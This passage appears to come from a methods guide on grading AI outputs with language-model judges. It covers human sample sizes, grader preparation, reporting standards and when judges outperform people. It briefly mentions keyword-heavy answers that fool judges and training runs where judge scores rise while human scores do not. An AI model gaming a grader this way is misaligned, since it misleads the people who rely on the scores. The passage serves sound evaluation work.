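Similar J values don't guarantee a safe comparison. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and Gemma 4 31B graded both with similar J values, 0.64 for one and 0.67 for the other. Applying the same correction to both still produced a false gap of about 6 points. Comparing a steered model with its original version carries the same risk, so people should grade a sample of answers from each.

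### How many answers people should grade

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per condition and says the corrected tests should not be used with fewer than 15. These are minimums for the statistics to work properly, but the resulting estimate may still be too rough for the decision at hand.

The number needed depends on how well the judge predicts human grades. Kim gives the following approximation, where n* is the number of human grades the team would want if it had no judge, N is the number of answers the judge grades, n is the number people grade, and R² is the squared correlation between the two:

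1/n* ≈ (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − R²)]

Suppose a team wants the precision of 200 human grades and has a judge grade 2,000 answers. If the R² between judge and human grades is 0.70, people need to grade 65 answers. More judge grades cannot bring this below 200 × (1 − 0.70), or 60. An R² of 0.70 is optimistic for many tasks, since it means a correlation of about 0.84. GPT-4's coherence scores for news summaries had a correlation of only 0.58 with human ratings, which would require about 138 human grades. A team that uses a pilot on ordinary answers to set the size of its human sample may therefore collect too few grades if the correlation is weaker on keyword-heavy, incoherent answers.

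Some published examples need the same caution. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which about 200 human grades give a 95 percent interval narrower than 10 percentage points. The judge has a specificity of 0.70 and passes 30 percent of answers, so the estimated true rate is 0 and the interval can't extend below 0. If the same judge passed half the answers, their variance formula would require nearly 900 human grades for an interval that narrow.

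*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested prediction-powered intervals on three benchmarks, using correct labels for only 5 percent of items. The intervals contained the true value 89 to 95 percent of the time, close to the intended 95 percent.

People can also grade more answers where the judge is weak. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 answers, one with an R² of 0.8 and the other with 0.3. The most efficient plan has people grade 33 answers from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. A poor plan needs 195 for the same precision. Compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, though, the best plan saves at most about 13 percent in Kim's examples, and only about 2 percent when the groups are fairly similar.

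### Preparing the human graders

Human graders need practice before their grades count. A team can have them all grade the same few answers, including a keyword-heavy one, and clarify the instructions where they disagree. The final sample should exclude these practice answers and any answers used to adjust the language-model judge's prompt. Arawjo warns that even an informal change to the prompt after looking at the human-graded answers will make the judge's errors seem smaller than they are.

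People should then grade independently. DeShong and colleagues propose that experts never see the judge's scores. This is sensible because many graders in the MT-Bench study were willing to change their vote after seeing GPT-4's. Graders also shouldn't know which model or condition produced an answer, since they may expect a steered or attacked model to do badly. Having two people grade some of the same answers shows how far they agree. The team should decide in advance how to settle differences.

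Careful reading takes time, so on a fixed budget, 100 careful grades may be more useful than 300 hurried ones. Short excerpts can help reviewers sort simple numerical answers, but they are less suitable for judging coherence, which depends on how the whole answer fits together.

### What to report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. When people grade the answers, STREAM requires the report to describe the graders, how they graded, and how closely they agreed. When a model grades the answers, the report should name the model, describe any changes made to it and how it graded, and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automatic graders.

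This would make many evaluations easier to assess, but a report could meet the last requirement by comparing one judge with another. The jailbreak panels showed that judges share errors, and many of these would show up only in a comparison with people. McCaslin and colleagues also state that STREAM measures how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is.

The papers on statistical correction call for more detailed reporting. Fiedler recommends giving sensitivity, specificity and J with their uncertainty, and comparing J across models. Arawjo's checklist includes the judge's exact version and prompt, how the team chose answers for human grading, and the size of a human-only sample that would give the same precision. Reporting error rates under stress separately and publishing a few of the false passes would also help with keyword-heavy answers.

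Government guidance is still developing. The US standards institute NIST sought comments until March 31, 2026, on a draft that it describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and the NAAIMES guidance builds on that draft. NAAIMES warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a rubric might check for keywords because they are easy to detect.

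### When a judge is the better choice

Human grading isn't always better. Arawjo cites a study in which language-model judges outperformed crowdworkers at recognising empathy in text conversations. A second project at RAND, the research organisation behind the Judge Reliability Harness, found a similar result on other tasks. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of prompting a judge to grade essays, biology answers and replies to harmful requests. The simplest, a single rubric in one prompt, was the most accurate overall and reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline judges.

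In several cases, this judge matched or beat non-expert human graders while taking less than a thousandth of the time and money. The comparison with people was a small pilot, and the researchers still advise testing a judge against subject experts before using it.

For a large set of ordinary answers, replacing a well-tested language-model judge with paid nonexperts may raise the cost without improving accuracy. The money would be better spent on experts who grade a random sample and read the answers on which the conclusion depends. During training, when a model may produce thousands of answers an hour, the judge has to do most of the grading. People can still grade a fresh sample at regular intervals and stop the run if the judge's scores keep rising while their own do not.
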